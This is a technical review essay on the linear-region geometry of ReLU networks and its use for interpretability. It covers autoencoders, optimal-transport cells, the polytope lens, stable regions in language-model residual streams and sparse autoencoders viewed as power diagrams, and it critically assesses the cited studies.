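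The pictures of u and v can be very different, so a strong effect does not mean that the network preserves the change. For example, an autoencoder with three pixels and one latent dimension might have the code z = x1 + x2 and the reconstruction (z, 0, 0). The input change with the strongest effect brightens the first two pixels equally. Brightening each by 1 brightens the output's first pixel by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. The network reproduces a change exactly only if it affects the first pixel alone.

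To find the preserved changes, we look for a change d with AEd = λd and λ close to 1. We can avoid working with the large matrix AE by finding an eigenvector q of the two-by-two matrix EA with eigenvalue λ. Then d = Aq satisfies the equation, because AE(Aq) = A(EAq) = λAq. We can show d as a picture in which grey means no change, or add a little of it to the digit and subtract a little from it. If adding d makes a 4 lean further to the right, the autoencoder preserves slant around that 4. If λ is 0.5, it reproduces only half of the change.

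Cosentino and colleagues prove that if an autoencoder without biases perfectly reconstructs data lying on joined flat pieces, EA must be the identity matrix in every region. Both of its eigenvalues are then 1, so the network preserves every combination of the decoder's columns.

An autoencoder can reconstruct its data well and still give an inaccurate region map. When Lei and colleagues trained one on the surface of a human face, the reconstructed surface lay close to the original, but its flat pieces often faced the wrong way, and detail around the mouth was lost. The columns of A are the directions in which a piece extends, so pictures of preserved changes can be wrong too.

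### Regions without training data

In their main example, Lei and colleagues trained an autoencoder to map points on the surface of a Buddha statue from three dimensions to two and back. The encoder has five hidden layers that narrow from 768 units to 48, and the decoder reverses them. The reconstruction kept the fine details. They report 230,051 regions for 235,771 sample points and conclude that the network made a very fine partition to capture the shape.

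The two numbers are suspiciously close. If the count is the number of different activation patterns among the sample points, it could not have exceeded 235,771, however many regions the network has. It would then show only that almost every sample point had its own region. The first layer alone can divide three-dimensional space into up to 75 million regions, so an untrained network of this size might also separate most of the points. Counting the patterns before training would test this.

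Lei and colleagues also tested a smaller autoencoder, with half the units and an added penalty on the output surface. It kept the overall shape but lost detail, and the mapping was no longer one to one near the mouth and fingers. Because they changed the number of units and the penalty together, either could have caused the loss of detail.

Cosentino and colleagues counted the regions and data points inside balls of increasing radius for three types of autoencoder, two fully connected and one convolutional, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. At every radius there were far more regions than data points, so most regions contained no data. The training examples influence the maps on these empty regions only indirectly, because all regions share the same weights and the maps of neighbouring regions must agree where the regions meet.

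They therefore added a penalty that also acts on regions without data. It requires the decoder's maps on neighbouring regions to differ only by a small transformation, such as a slight rotation, which the network learns during training. They tested it with ten latent dimensions on MNIST and 13 time-series datasets. On all 14 datasets, the test error was lower than a plain autoencoder's, for example 10.13 instead of 12.01 on MNIST (in hundredths). A simpler penalty that compares decoded images instead of region maps reduced the MNIST error to 6.3, but raised the error on earthquake recordings from 56 to 99.

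Cosentino and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the distance between the decoder's surface and the true data, assuming that the decoder is right on one region, the penalty is zero and the learned transformations are the true ones. The bound is the sum of the radii of all regions. With two latent dimensions, this sum can grow as the number of regions increases. For example, if we cut a square of side 1 into n equal squares, each has a radius of about 0.7/√n, so the sum is about 0.7√n. The bound therefore does not imply, as they infer, that the surface would match the data as the number of regions goes to infinity.

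### Cells that belong to training images by design

Some papers on autoencoders contain similar drawings of polygons that come from optimal transport rather than from ReLU units. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. A paper can cover both subjects. *Geometric Understanding of Deep Learning*, for example, proposes optimal transport for the latent space but draws only the regions of ReLU networks.

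Liu, Guo and colleagues (2018) point out in *Latent Space Optimal Transport for Generative Models* that parts of a plain autoencoder's latent space contain no codes of real data, so decoding a random point may not give a realistic image. Optimal transport solves this problem by sending a random point in a square to the code of a training image. In *AE-OT-GAN*, An, Guo and colleagues (2020) divide the square into cells of equal area, one per training image, so with 60,000 MNIST images each cell would have 1/60,000 of the area. Among all such divisions, they choose the one with the smallest average squared distance between a point and its assigned code.

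This division is a power diagram with the codes as its sites. *A numerical algorithm for L2 semi-discrete optimal transport in 3D* (2014) describes adjusting the weights, which are the squared radii here, to give each cell the required size. For example, with the codes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 on a line from 0 to 1, assigning each point to its nearest code gives cells of length 0.15, 0.4 and 0.45. Squared radii of 0, −0.037 and −0.2 move the borders to 1/3 and 2/3, which makes the three cells equally long but leaves the code 0.2 outside its own cell.

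| | Decoder regions | Optimal transport cells |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the borders | the decoder's weights and biases | the codes and the required cell sizes |
| Number of pieces | depends on the network | one per training image |
| Training images per piece | none, one or many | exactly one, by design |
| Site | a sum of weight vectors | the code of a training image |

One training image per cell in an optimal transport diagram is therefore not evidence that the network stores its training images separately. The diagram still contains some information about the data, because neighbouring cells whose codes are far apart show a gap between those codes. An and colleagues create new images by blending the codes of neighbouring cells, but only if the codes are close together. According to *Convex Smoothed Autoencoder-Optimal Transport model* (2021), the earlier model they build on rejects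 random points near such gaps to avoid images that mix two kinds of data.

### Distances, neighbours and gaps in the latent plane

The scale of the latent plane is arbitrary, like its axes. *Physics and Chemistry from Parsimonious Representations* (2023) shows an MNIST autoencoder whose codes range from about −100 to 100 in both dimensions. Dividing the codes by 100 and multiplying the decoder's first-layer weights by 100 would leave every reconstruction unchanged, but each polygon would shrink to a ten-thousandth of its area. The region density in the latent plane therefore means little on its own. Dividing the density by the stretching factor gives the number of regions per unit of surface area, which doesn't depend on the scale.

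Distances depend on direction as well. In the second square of the three-pixel example, a unit step along z1 changes the image by 11.2, while a unit step along z2 changes it by 1, so a circle in that part of the latent plane becomes a long ellipse on the surface. Even an area factor of 1 does not rule out distortion, because the decoder could stretch one direction a hundredfold and shrink the other by the same amount.

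Two dimensions are also too few for MNIST. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites earlier work that achieved accurate reconstructions with five latent dimensions. Balestriero, Paris and Baraniuk prove that if a generator has fewer latent dimensions than the data, its best possible error keeps growing as the data set grows. In their example, which used 100 to 1,000 points from a flat five-dimensional space, the error rose with the number of points when the generator had fewer than five latent dimensions and was zero otherwise.

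An autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space has to put some unlike digits close together, and it can put similar digits far apart. In the MNIST example from *Physics and Chemistry from Parsimonious Representations*, features of different digits overlap in the latent plane. The plane also limits which digits can be neighbours, since at most four connected areas in a plane can all border one another. If each of the ten digits occupies one connected area, some pairs cannot share a border, and every path between them passes through other digits or empty space.

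Some gaps come from the shape of the data. Images of a bar that turns through 180 degrees form a closed loop, because the last image is the same as the first. If the encoder arranges their codes in a ring, the area inside the ring contains no data. The decoder still divides that area into polygons that look no different from the others, and it produces an image for every point in them.

*Semiotics Networks Representing Perceptual Inference* (2023) draws the latent planes of two MNIST autoencoders, one for odd and one for even digits, as grids of decoded images. Each grid fills the whole rectangle around the codes, including any gaps between them. Plotting the codes of test images over such a grid, or over the polygons, shows which parts contain data.

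Another check is to decode a latent point and encode the result. If the new code is far from the original point, the encoder maps the decoded image to a different part of the latent space. *Semiotics Networks Representing Perceptual Inference* repeats this round trip from 2,000 random latent points per autoencoder to see whether the code stops changing. For the autoencoder trained on odd digits, the code never settled for 247 of the points. A code that settles may still not represent a digit, because an autoencoder can also return an unrealistic image unchanged.

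## Whether regions correspond to what a network represents

A region is an exact piece of the function that a network computes, but it is a unit of meaning only if the inputs in it share something the network has learned to recognise, such as a digit, a writing style or a topic. Otherwise regions are like the triangles in a computer model of a face, which together describe the surface exactly but do not individually correspond to features such as the nose.

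### One image per region

In their 2019 paper on power diagrams, Balestriero and colleagues counted how many images of a data set fall into the same region. They never found two images in one region, at any stage of training, in networks of ordinary size with accuracy at or near the best of the time. Images shared regions only when they made a network drastically smaller and looked at the coarse partition formed by its first layers.

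Random weights are enough to explain this. In a first layer with random weights and no biases, a unit has different states at two images if its hyperplane passes between them. This happens with probability θ/180, where θ is the angle in degrees between the images as seen from the origin. For two images 20 degrees apart, the probability is 1/9, so the chance that all 200 units of a layer have the same states at both images is (8/9)^200, or about 6 in 10^11. The MNIST training set has 1.8 billion pairs of images, so even if every pair were only 20 degrees apart, we would expect about 0.1 pairs to share a pattern. A wider layer separates much closer pairs. With 1,024 units, two images 2 degrees apart share a first-layer pattern about once in 90,000 cases, and later layers can only split the regions further.

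Finding one image per region is therefore not evidence that a network has memorised its images, but it does mean that single regions can't be interpreted as categories. The region around a handwritten 4 contains no other 4 from the data set, so it cannot represent what the 4s have in common. It may also contain points that the network assigns to other digits, as Zhang and Wu found.

### How much neighbouring regions differ

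Regions might still have a meaning in groups, if regions that lie close together apply nearly the same map. In a wide network they do so even before training. Take a network with one hidden layer of m units and a single output. Its region map has one row, which is the sum of one contribution from each unit that is on. If half the units are on and their contributions have equal lengths and random directions, the row is about √(m/2) times as long as a single contribution. Crossing a border adds or removes one contribution, so it changes the row by about

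√(2/m)

of its length. This is 20% for 50 units and 4% for 1,024. After k borders that belong to different units, the change is about √(2k/m), so crossing 100 borders in the larger network changes the row by 44%.

Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, tested whether the number of regions reflects how much a trained network's output bends. They shifted each of 1,024 CIFAR images around a small circle, joined the shifted copies with straight segments, and counted the regions along the resulting path. They also measured each segment's absolute deviation, which is the area between the network's output and a straight line joining its values at the segment's two ends.

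The two measures can differ widely. Suppose an output starts and ends at 0 on a path of length 1. If it rises steadily to 1 at the midpoint and falls steadily back, the path has two regions and a deviation of 0.5. If it instead has 100 equal teeth of height 0.01, the path has 200 regions and a deviation of 0.005.

In trained networks, the measures were almost unrelated. Their rank correlation across paths ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, where 1 would mean that both put the paths in the same order. When Gamba and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones, the deviation of VGG8, a small convolutional network, rose on every path, while its number of regions fell on almost every path.

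They also trained ResNet18 networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. Test error and the deviation both peaked at the width where the networks could just fit all the training labels, then fell in wider networks, while the number of regions kept rising. In the rough model above, widening a layer makes the change at each border smaller but adds borders in proportion, so the total change along a path stays about the same. The fall in deviation therefore suggests that the widest networks learned smoother functions.

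Gamba and colleagues describe this as growing similarity between neighbouring regions. They infer it from the two totals, without comparing the maps on either side of a border. Deviation also depends on the scale of the class scores, so a network with smaller scores would have a lower deviation even if it made the same predictions. Still, the experiments show that borders differ greatly in importance, which is a reason to look at groups of regions.

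### The polytope lens

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, make the most developed case that groups of regions carry meaning. They study the space of a hidden layer's possible outputs. The later layers form a network that takes these outputs as its input, so they divide the space into regions. For a late layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, this space has 40,768 dimensions.

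Black and colleagues begin by noting that single units often respond to unrelated things. For example, one unit in InceptionV1 responds to dog noses and metal poles. Many researchers therefore look for features in directions, meaning weighted combinations of units. But a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, and then the directions overlap and interfere with each other. The meaning of a direction can also depend on scale. When Black and colleagues multiplied the hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar by a constant, the direction of the activations stayed the same, but the network's prediction changed to cheetah.

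They propose that a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar maps, and derive three predictions.

The first is that such groups have a single meaning even where directions have several. They looked for groups by running HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of points, on activations from InceptionV1 and from GPT2-small, an early language model. Most clusters had one recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or a particular emotional state. Clustering only the on/off patterns in GPT2-small also produced meaningful groups. One cluster in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained terms for groups of patients in medical trials.

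Groups of regions had no clear advantage over directions in a test by Black and colleagues. They extracted 64 directions from the fourth layer of GPT2-small with non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each activation vector as a sum of positive amounts of a few directions. Like the groups of regions, these directions each had largely one meaning. The researchers conclude that some directions mean the same thing in all regions of a layer.

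The second prediction is that more borders lie between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class. Black and colleagues counted the units whose states differed between two images, then divided by the distance between the images' activation vectors. This density was higher for images of different classes than for images of the same class in trained InceptionV1, but not in an untrained copy. The difference was small but statistically very clear, and it grew towards the output. The result matches what Novak and colleagues and Özkan and Hirsch found in the input space of much smaller networks.

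The third prediction was that, as we scale up an activation vector, the predicted class would change where the vector crosses many borders. This was only partly true. Borders were densest about halfway between the origin and the original vector, but the class often changed farther out, where there were few borders.

Such changes are possible because one region can contain several predicted classes. Suppose that multiplying the vector by t gives a cougar score of 2t + 10 and a cheetah score of 3t + 5. The prediction changes from cougar to cheetah at t = 5, although no unit switches.

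### What grouping patterns adds

Clusters with a single meaning are weak evidence that regions in particular correspond to what a network represents. Networks generally produce similar activations for similar inputs, so any method that groups nearby activations should find clusters with a recognisable meaning. Black and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to searching for nearest neighbours.

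On/off patterns work too, which they call mildly surprising because the patterns seem to discard all magnitudes. But a long pattern retains almost all the information about angles. In a layer of random units without biases, the expected share of units with different states at two vectors is θ/180, as before. GPT2-small has 3,072 MLP units per layer, and with that many random units, the share would give the angle with a standard error of at most 1.6 degrees. Clustering the patterns would then be nearly the same as clustering the vectors by angle. Trained units are not random, so their patterns could contain more than information about angles. Repeating the clustering with random units applied to the same activations would test this. If the clusters were just as meaningful, the positions of the learned borders would add nothing.

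Patterns have one clear advantage over activations because rescaling a unit and compensating in the next layer changes the distances between activation vectors but not the patterns.

Other choices still affect the groups. The usual distance between two patterns is the number of units in which they differ, so a unit with almost no influence on the output counts as much as a decisive one. Replacing one unit with two identical units that each contribute half as much to the output would leave the function unchanged but double that unit's weight in the distance. The researcher also chooses which layers to include and how large a cluster must be. For InceptionV1, Black and colleagues drew their examples from clusters with enough images and judged the meanings by eye.

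A more basic objection is that clusters do not combine. A network's representation of a duck on a sunny day can combine a "duck" direction with a "sunny" direction, and the same "sunny" direction can appear in its representation of a street. A clustering assigns each picture to only one group. Distinguishing all combinations of 20 independent yes/no properties takes 20 directions but 2^20 clusters, about a million. Black and colleagues see the same problem and suggest looking for directions, rather than clusters, in the space of patterns. They say they are unsure whether the benefits of their approach outweigh its drawbacks.

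Counting borders may also be unnecessary for finding out how much a network's behaviour changes between two inputs. We can directly measure the change in the output, as Gamba and colleagues did, or the change in the map. This accounts for how much each border matters, and it also works for networks without exact regions. The activation pattern adds a record of which units caused the change.

### Fewer, larger pieces

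Other researchers try to replace the full partition with a few pieces that people can inspect. Sattelberg and colleagues tried this with ten clusters of maps per digit. Gamba and colleagues mention another attempt, by Trimmel and others, which keeps only the regions that contain training data and recovers part of the original network's performance. This leaves at most one region per training example, but that limit is still tens of thousands for MNIST.

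Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, fix the states of only some units. Their example has two inputs and two first-layer units, max(0, x2 − x1) and max(0, x1 + x2 − 4). A second-layer unit subtracts the second unit's output from the first's, adds 2 and applies a ReLU. The network then subtracts 1 to get its output, and assigns the input to the positive class if that output is positive.

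At the point (1, 4), all three units are on and the network outputs 3. The region map is −2x1 + 5, so x2 seems to have no influence. But it does have an influence through each first-layer unit separately:

| Part of the output | Formula | Value at (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| through the first unit | x2 − x1 | 3 |
| through the second unit | 4 − x1 − x2 | −1 |
| constant | 1 | 1 |

Raising x2 increases the first part and reduces the second by the same amount. Lim and colleagues explain the positive prediction using only the first part, so in their explanation x2 supports the prediction. Their algorithm chooses units in larger networks by working backwards from the last hidden layer. It gives each unit a score between 0 and 1 for how much it favours the predicted class, and keeps a limited number of units that score above 1 divided by the number of classes. In the example, the first-layer units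 score 0.95 and 0.27 and the threshold is 0.5, so the algorithm keeps only the first.

The explanation ignores the second unit in the first layer, so it applies whether that unit is on or off and covers two regions of the full partition. In larger networks, one explanation can cover far more regions. Varying the number of units also changes whether the explanation covers a whole fox or just its eyes or ears.

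The pieces obtained this way can overlap, so they don't form a partition. An explanation also omits units that count against the prediction, so in the example it gives 3 + 1 = 4 where the network outputs 3. Lim and colleagues consider their explanations more consistent than region maps, but some of that consistency comes from selecting only units that agree with the prediction.

Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, reduce the partition to a chosen number K of groups. They first train a wide network with one hidden layer to imitate a deep one. Then they cluster the on/off patterns of that hidden layer, giving more weight to units that are on, and fit one linear model per group. Finally, they train a linear classifier, which they call the explanatory gate, to predict an input's group.

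On MNIST, the result is nearly as accurate as the deep network, and the groups look like writing styles. One group contains formally written 1s, another contains strongly slanted 1s, and a third contains 1s written as thin upright strokes. The 3s vary similarly between groups. On CIFAR-10, the groups separate dogs by pose, such as close-ups of the head and side views. These are the most readable groups of patterns so far, but they do not correspond to the classes. Each group can contain many different digits, which the group's linear model classifies.

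The groups come from the imitating network, so they describe the deep network only to the extent that the two share inner workings as well as outputs. For images, the linear models operate on features from convolutional layers rather than on pixels. Those layers do much of the processing, and even a single linear model on good features can classify MNIST well.

Third, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a few directions in the space of learned features can describe the groups almost exactly, without reference to activation patterns. The explanatory gate predicts the groups almost perfectly on both datasets. It picks the largest of K affine functions, so by the identity behind power diagrams, its own groups are the cells of a power diagram with only K sites.

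Using more groups lets the linear models follow the network more closely, but it leaves fewer examples in each group and makes it easier for a small disturbance to move an input into another group. In a simplified setting, Cheng and colleagues prove a guarantee against such moves. It covers an input only if the input's group leads the closest competing group by a margin that grows with √(2 log(K − 1)), where K is the number of groups. Going from 10 groups to 150, the number they used for a house-price data set, raises the required margin by about half.

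### Parts of a transformer without exact regions

A transformer keeps a vector for every token (a word or part of a word) in its text. Each layer reads these vectors and adds to them, so researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, writes one layer as two steps:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

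The additions cause no difficulty, since they work like the skip connections in a ResNet. Three other parts usually prevent exact regions.

| Part | What it computes | Simplest approximation |
|---|---|---|
| smooth activation, such as GELU | h × Φ(h), where Φ(h) is the chance that a standard normal number is below h | treat the unit as on if h is positive |
| softmax attention | an average of vectors from several tokens, with weights that depend on all of them | keep the weights fixed |
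| normalisation | the vector divided by its length or spread | keep the divisor fixed |

For a GELU, we can read Φ(h) as the degree to which a unit is on. A unit with h = 3 is 99.9% on, so treating it as fully on is accurate, but a unit with h = 0.5 is only 69% on. If the sums in a layer have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about two thirds of the units are between 16% and 84% on, so an on/off pattern describes them poorly.

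Zhang and Wu described how to define regions for smooth activations as an open problem, and suggested replacing the activation function with a piecewise linear approximation. Black and colleagues pointed to earlier work that instead uses soft regions, which have blurred borders.

Attention is harder to approximate. Its scores are products of two vectors that both depend on the input, so they are quadratic even before the softmax. Fixing the attention weights gives a linear function, but this approximation is accurate only for input changes too small to affect which tokens the model attends to. Black and colleagues leave open how to describe regions when tokens interact through attention.

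Normalisation changes the shape of the borders and weakens the argument from scale. Suppose a layer first rescales the vector x, which has n entries, to length √n. A ReLU unit that reads the result is on where

√n (w·x) / |x| + b > 0

The inequality depends only on the angle between x and w, so the unit's boundary is a cone with its tip at the origin. The regions therefore consist of whole rays, as in a network without biases, and each region corresponds to a set of directions. This favours features that are directions, because the layer cannot use the length of its input.

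The argument holds within one feed-forward step. The step then adds its output to the vector from before the rescaling, which changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one, so length can still affect later layers. Black and colleagues also stress that regions and meaningful directions are compatible, and that any full account has to explain what the nonlinear parts do.

### Stable regions in language models

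Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) avoid these difficulties by looking only at outputs. Their paper, *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, defines a stable region as a part of the residual stream where small changes hardly affect the model's output, while crossing the region's boundary changes the output a lot.

To look for such regions, researchers run a model on two prompts, A and B, and record the last token's vector after the first layer. Then they run prompt A again, but replace that vector with a mixture of the two vectors, moving from A's to B's in 50 steps. At each step they measure how far the model's final vector has moved from the original, as a share of the total change.

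For prompts with clearly different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very", the output barely changes at first, then jumps and levels off. For prompts with similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changes at a steady rate. Janiak and colleagues also tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on models from two families, OLMo and Qwen2, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The typical jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training. Models with random weights had hardly any jump. Results were similar in several other families, but not in Gemma.

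They also took a slice through three vectors and coloured each point by how similar its output was to the outputs at those three vectors. Before training, the colours blend smoothly. During training, patches of solid colour appear and their edges sharpen. This resembles what happens in the image classifiers whose unit boundaries gather near the decision boundary late in training, although the language model's pictures show outputs, not unit boundaries.

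Janiak and colleagues suggest that stable regions correspond to differences in meaning, but the evidence is mixed. Among the unrelated prompts, the pairs with the steadiest change were always pairs whose two prompts ended in the same token, such as two unconnected passages ending in "the". After only one layer, the vector for the last token probably depends mostly on that token, and the rest of prompt A stays in place during the test. The two vectors may therefore be very close, and almost any smooth function looks straight over a short distance. The measure divides by the total change, so it doesn't show how small that change was. The pairs with similar meanings and different last tokens are better evidence, but there are only three, and the contrast with dissimilar pairs was weaker in larger Qwen2 models.

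Janiak and colleagues also argue that stable regions are much larger than activation regions, though they call their evidence on size indirect. Between two prompts they usually saw one jump, while hundreds or thousands of the last layer's 4,864 gates changed sign. A gate is a unit that controls how much of another unit's output passes through. But this count compares only the two ends of the path. The last layer's input presumably changes most at the jump, so many of the gates could switch there, and the count would then be weak evidence about the flat stretches on either side. Counting sign changes within a flat stretch would settle this. In early layers, where the input changes steadily along the path, many gates probably do switch without affecting the output.

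If the claim about size is right, then in language models, as in small networks, most unit boundaries matter little and any meaningful pieces are much larger than single regions. Even an accurate drawing of a language model's unit boundaries would then not show where the stable regions are.

### Sparse autoencoders as power diagrams

Sparse autoencoders connect power diagrams to the study of language models. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x of activations from the model and reconstructs it from a code that can have many more entries than x, almost all of them zero. Researchers hope that each entry stands for one feature with a single meaning. A TopK autoencoder computes w·x + b for each feature and keeps only the K largest values in the code.

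Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) prove in *SplInterp* that a TopK autoencoder divides its input space into a K-th-order power diagram. Each feature has a site w and a squared radius 2b + |w|², as in the power diagram of a ReLU unit, but each point belongs to the K sites with the smallest squared distance minus squared radius, instead of only one. The table shows an example with three features, no biases and K = 2 at the point (2, 1).

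| Site w | Sum w·x | Squared radius | Squared distance minus squared radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| (−1, −1) | −3 | 2 | 13 − 2 = 11 |

The first two features have the largest sums and the smallest values in the last column, so the code keeps them. The cell is the set of points where the code keeps exactly these two. A K-th-order diagram is also an ordinary power diagram in which each cell has a single site, the average of its K original sites. Here that site is (0.5, 0.5).

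Budd and colleagues prove this only for TopK. For ReLU autoencoders, the earlier theorem on ReLU layers gives a power diagram, because the encoder is a single ReLU layer. The theorem also covers JumpReLU, a variant that sets every sum below a threshold to zero, since subtracting the threshold from the bias gives a ReLU layer with the same cells. Unlike the output of a ReLU network, the output of a TopK or JumpReLU autoencoder can jump at the border between two cells.

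In these autoencoders, the feature is the intended unit of meaning, and a cell is a combination of features. One experiment by Budd and colleagues uses 4,096 features with K = 320, which allows about 10^486 combinations. That is too many cells to interpret one by one, but interpreting 4,096 features is manageable.

Budd and colleagues also work out how much accuracy is lost when cells share features. The most accurate piecewise affine autoencoder would choose the best directions separately in each cell, but the first entry of its code would then mean unrelated things in different cells. A sparse autoencoder uses the same features everywhere and is less accurate as a result. In a test with 100 points in three clusters, its error was lower than if each point were replaced by its cluster's centre, but higher than with a separate best direction for each cluster.

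This result is exact even for the largest language models because it concerns only the autoencoder, which takes its inputs from the language model. For the same reason, the cells do not show where the language model's behaviour changes. Its output may hardly change at a border where the autoencoder exchanges one feature for another. In experiments on MNIST and the language model Gemma-2-2B, Budd and colleagues compare ways of training the autoencoder but do not test whether its cells have a meaning.

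Heap and others trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The features scored about as well in automated interpretability tests as features from trained transformers. A feature or cluster that people can easily label may reflect structure in the input data that even an untrained network passes on. Clusters of activation patterns need the same comparison with random weights before they count as something the network has learned.
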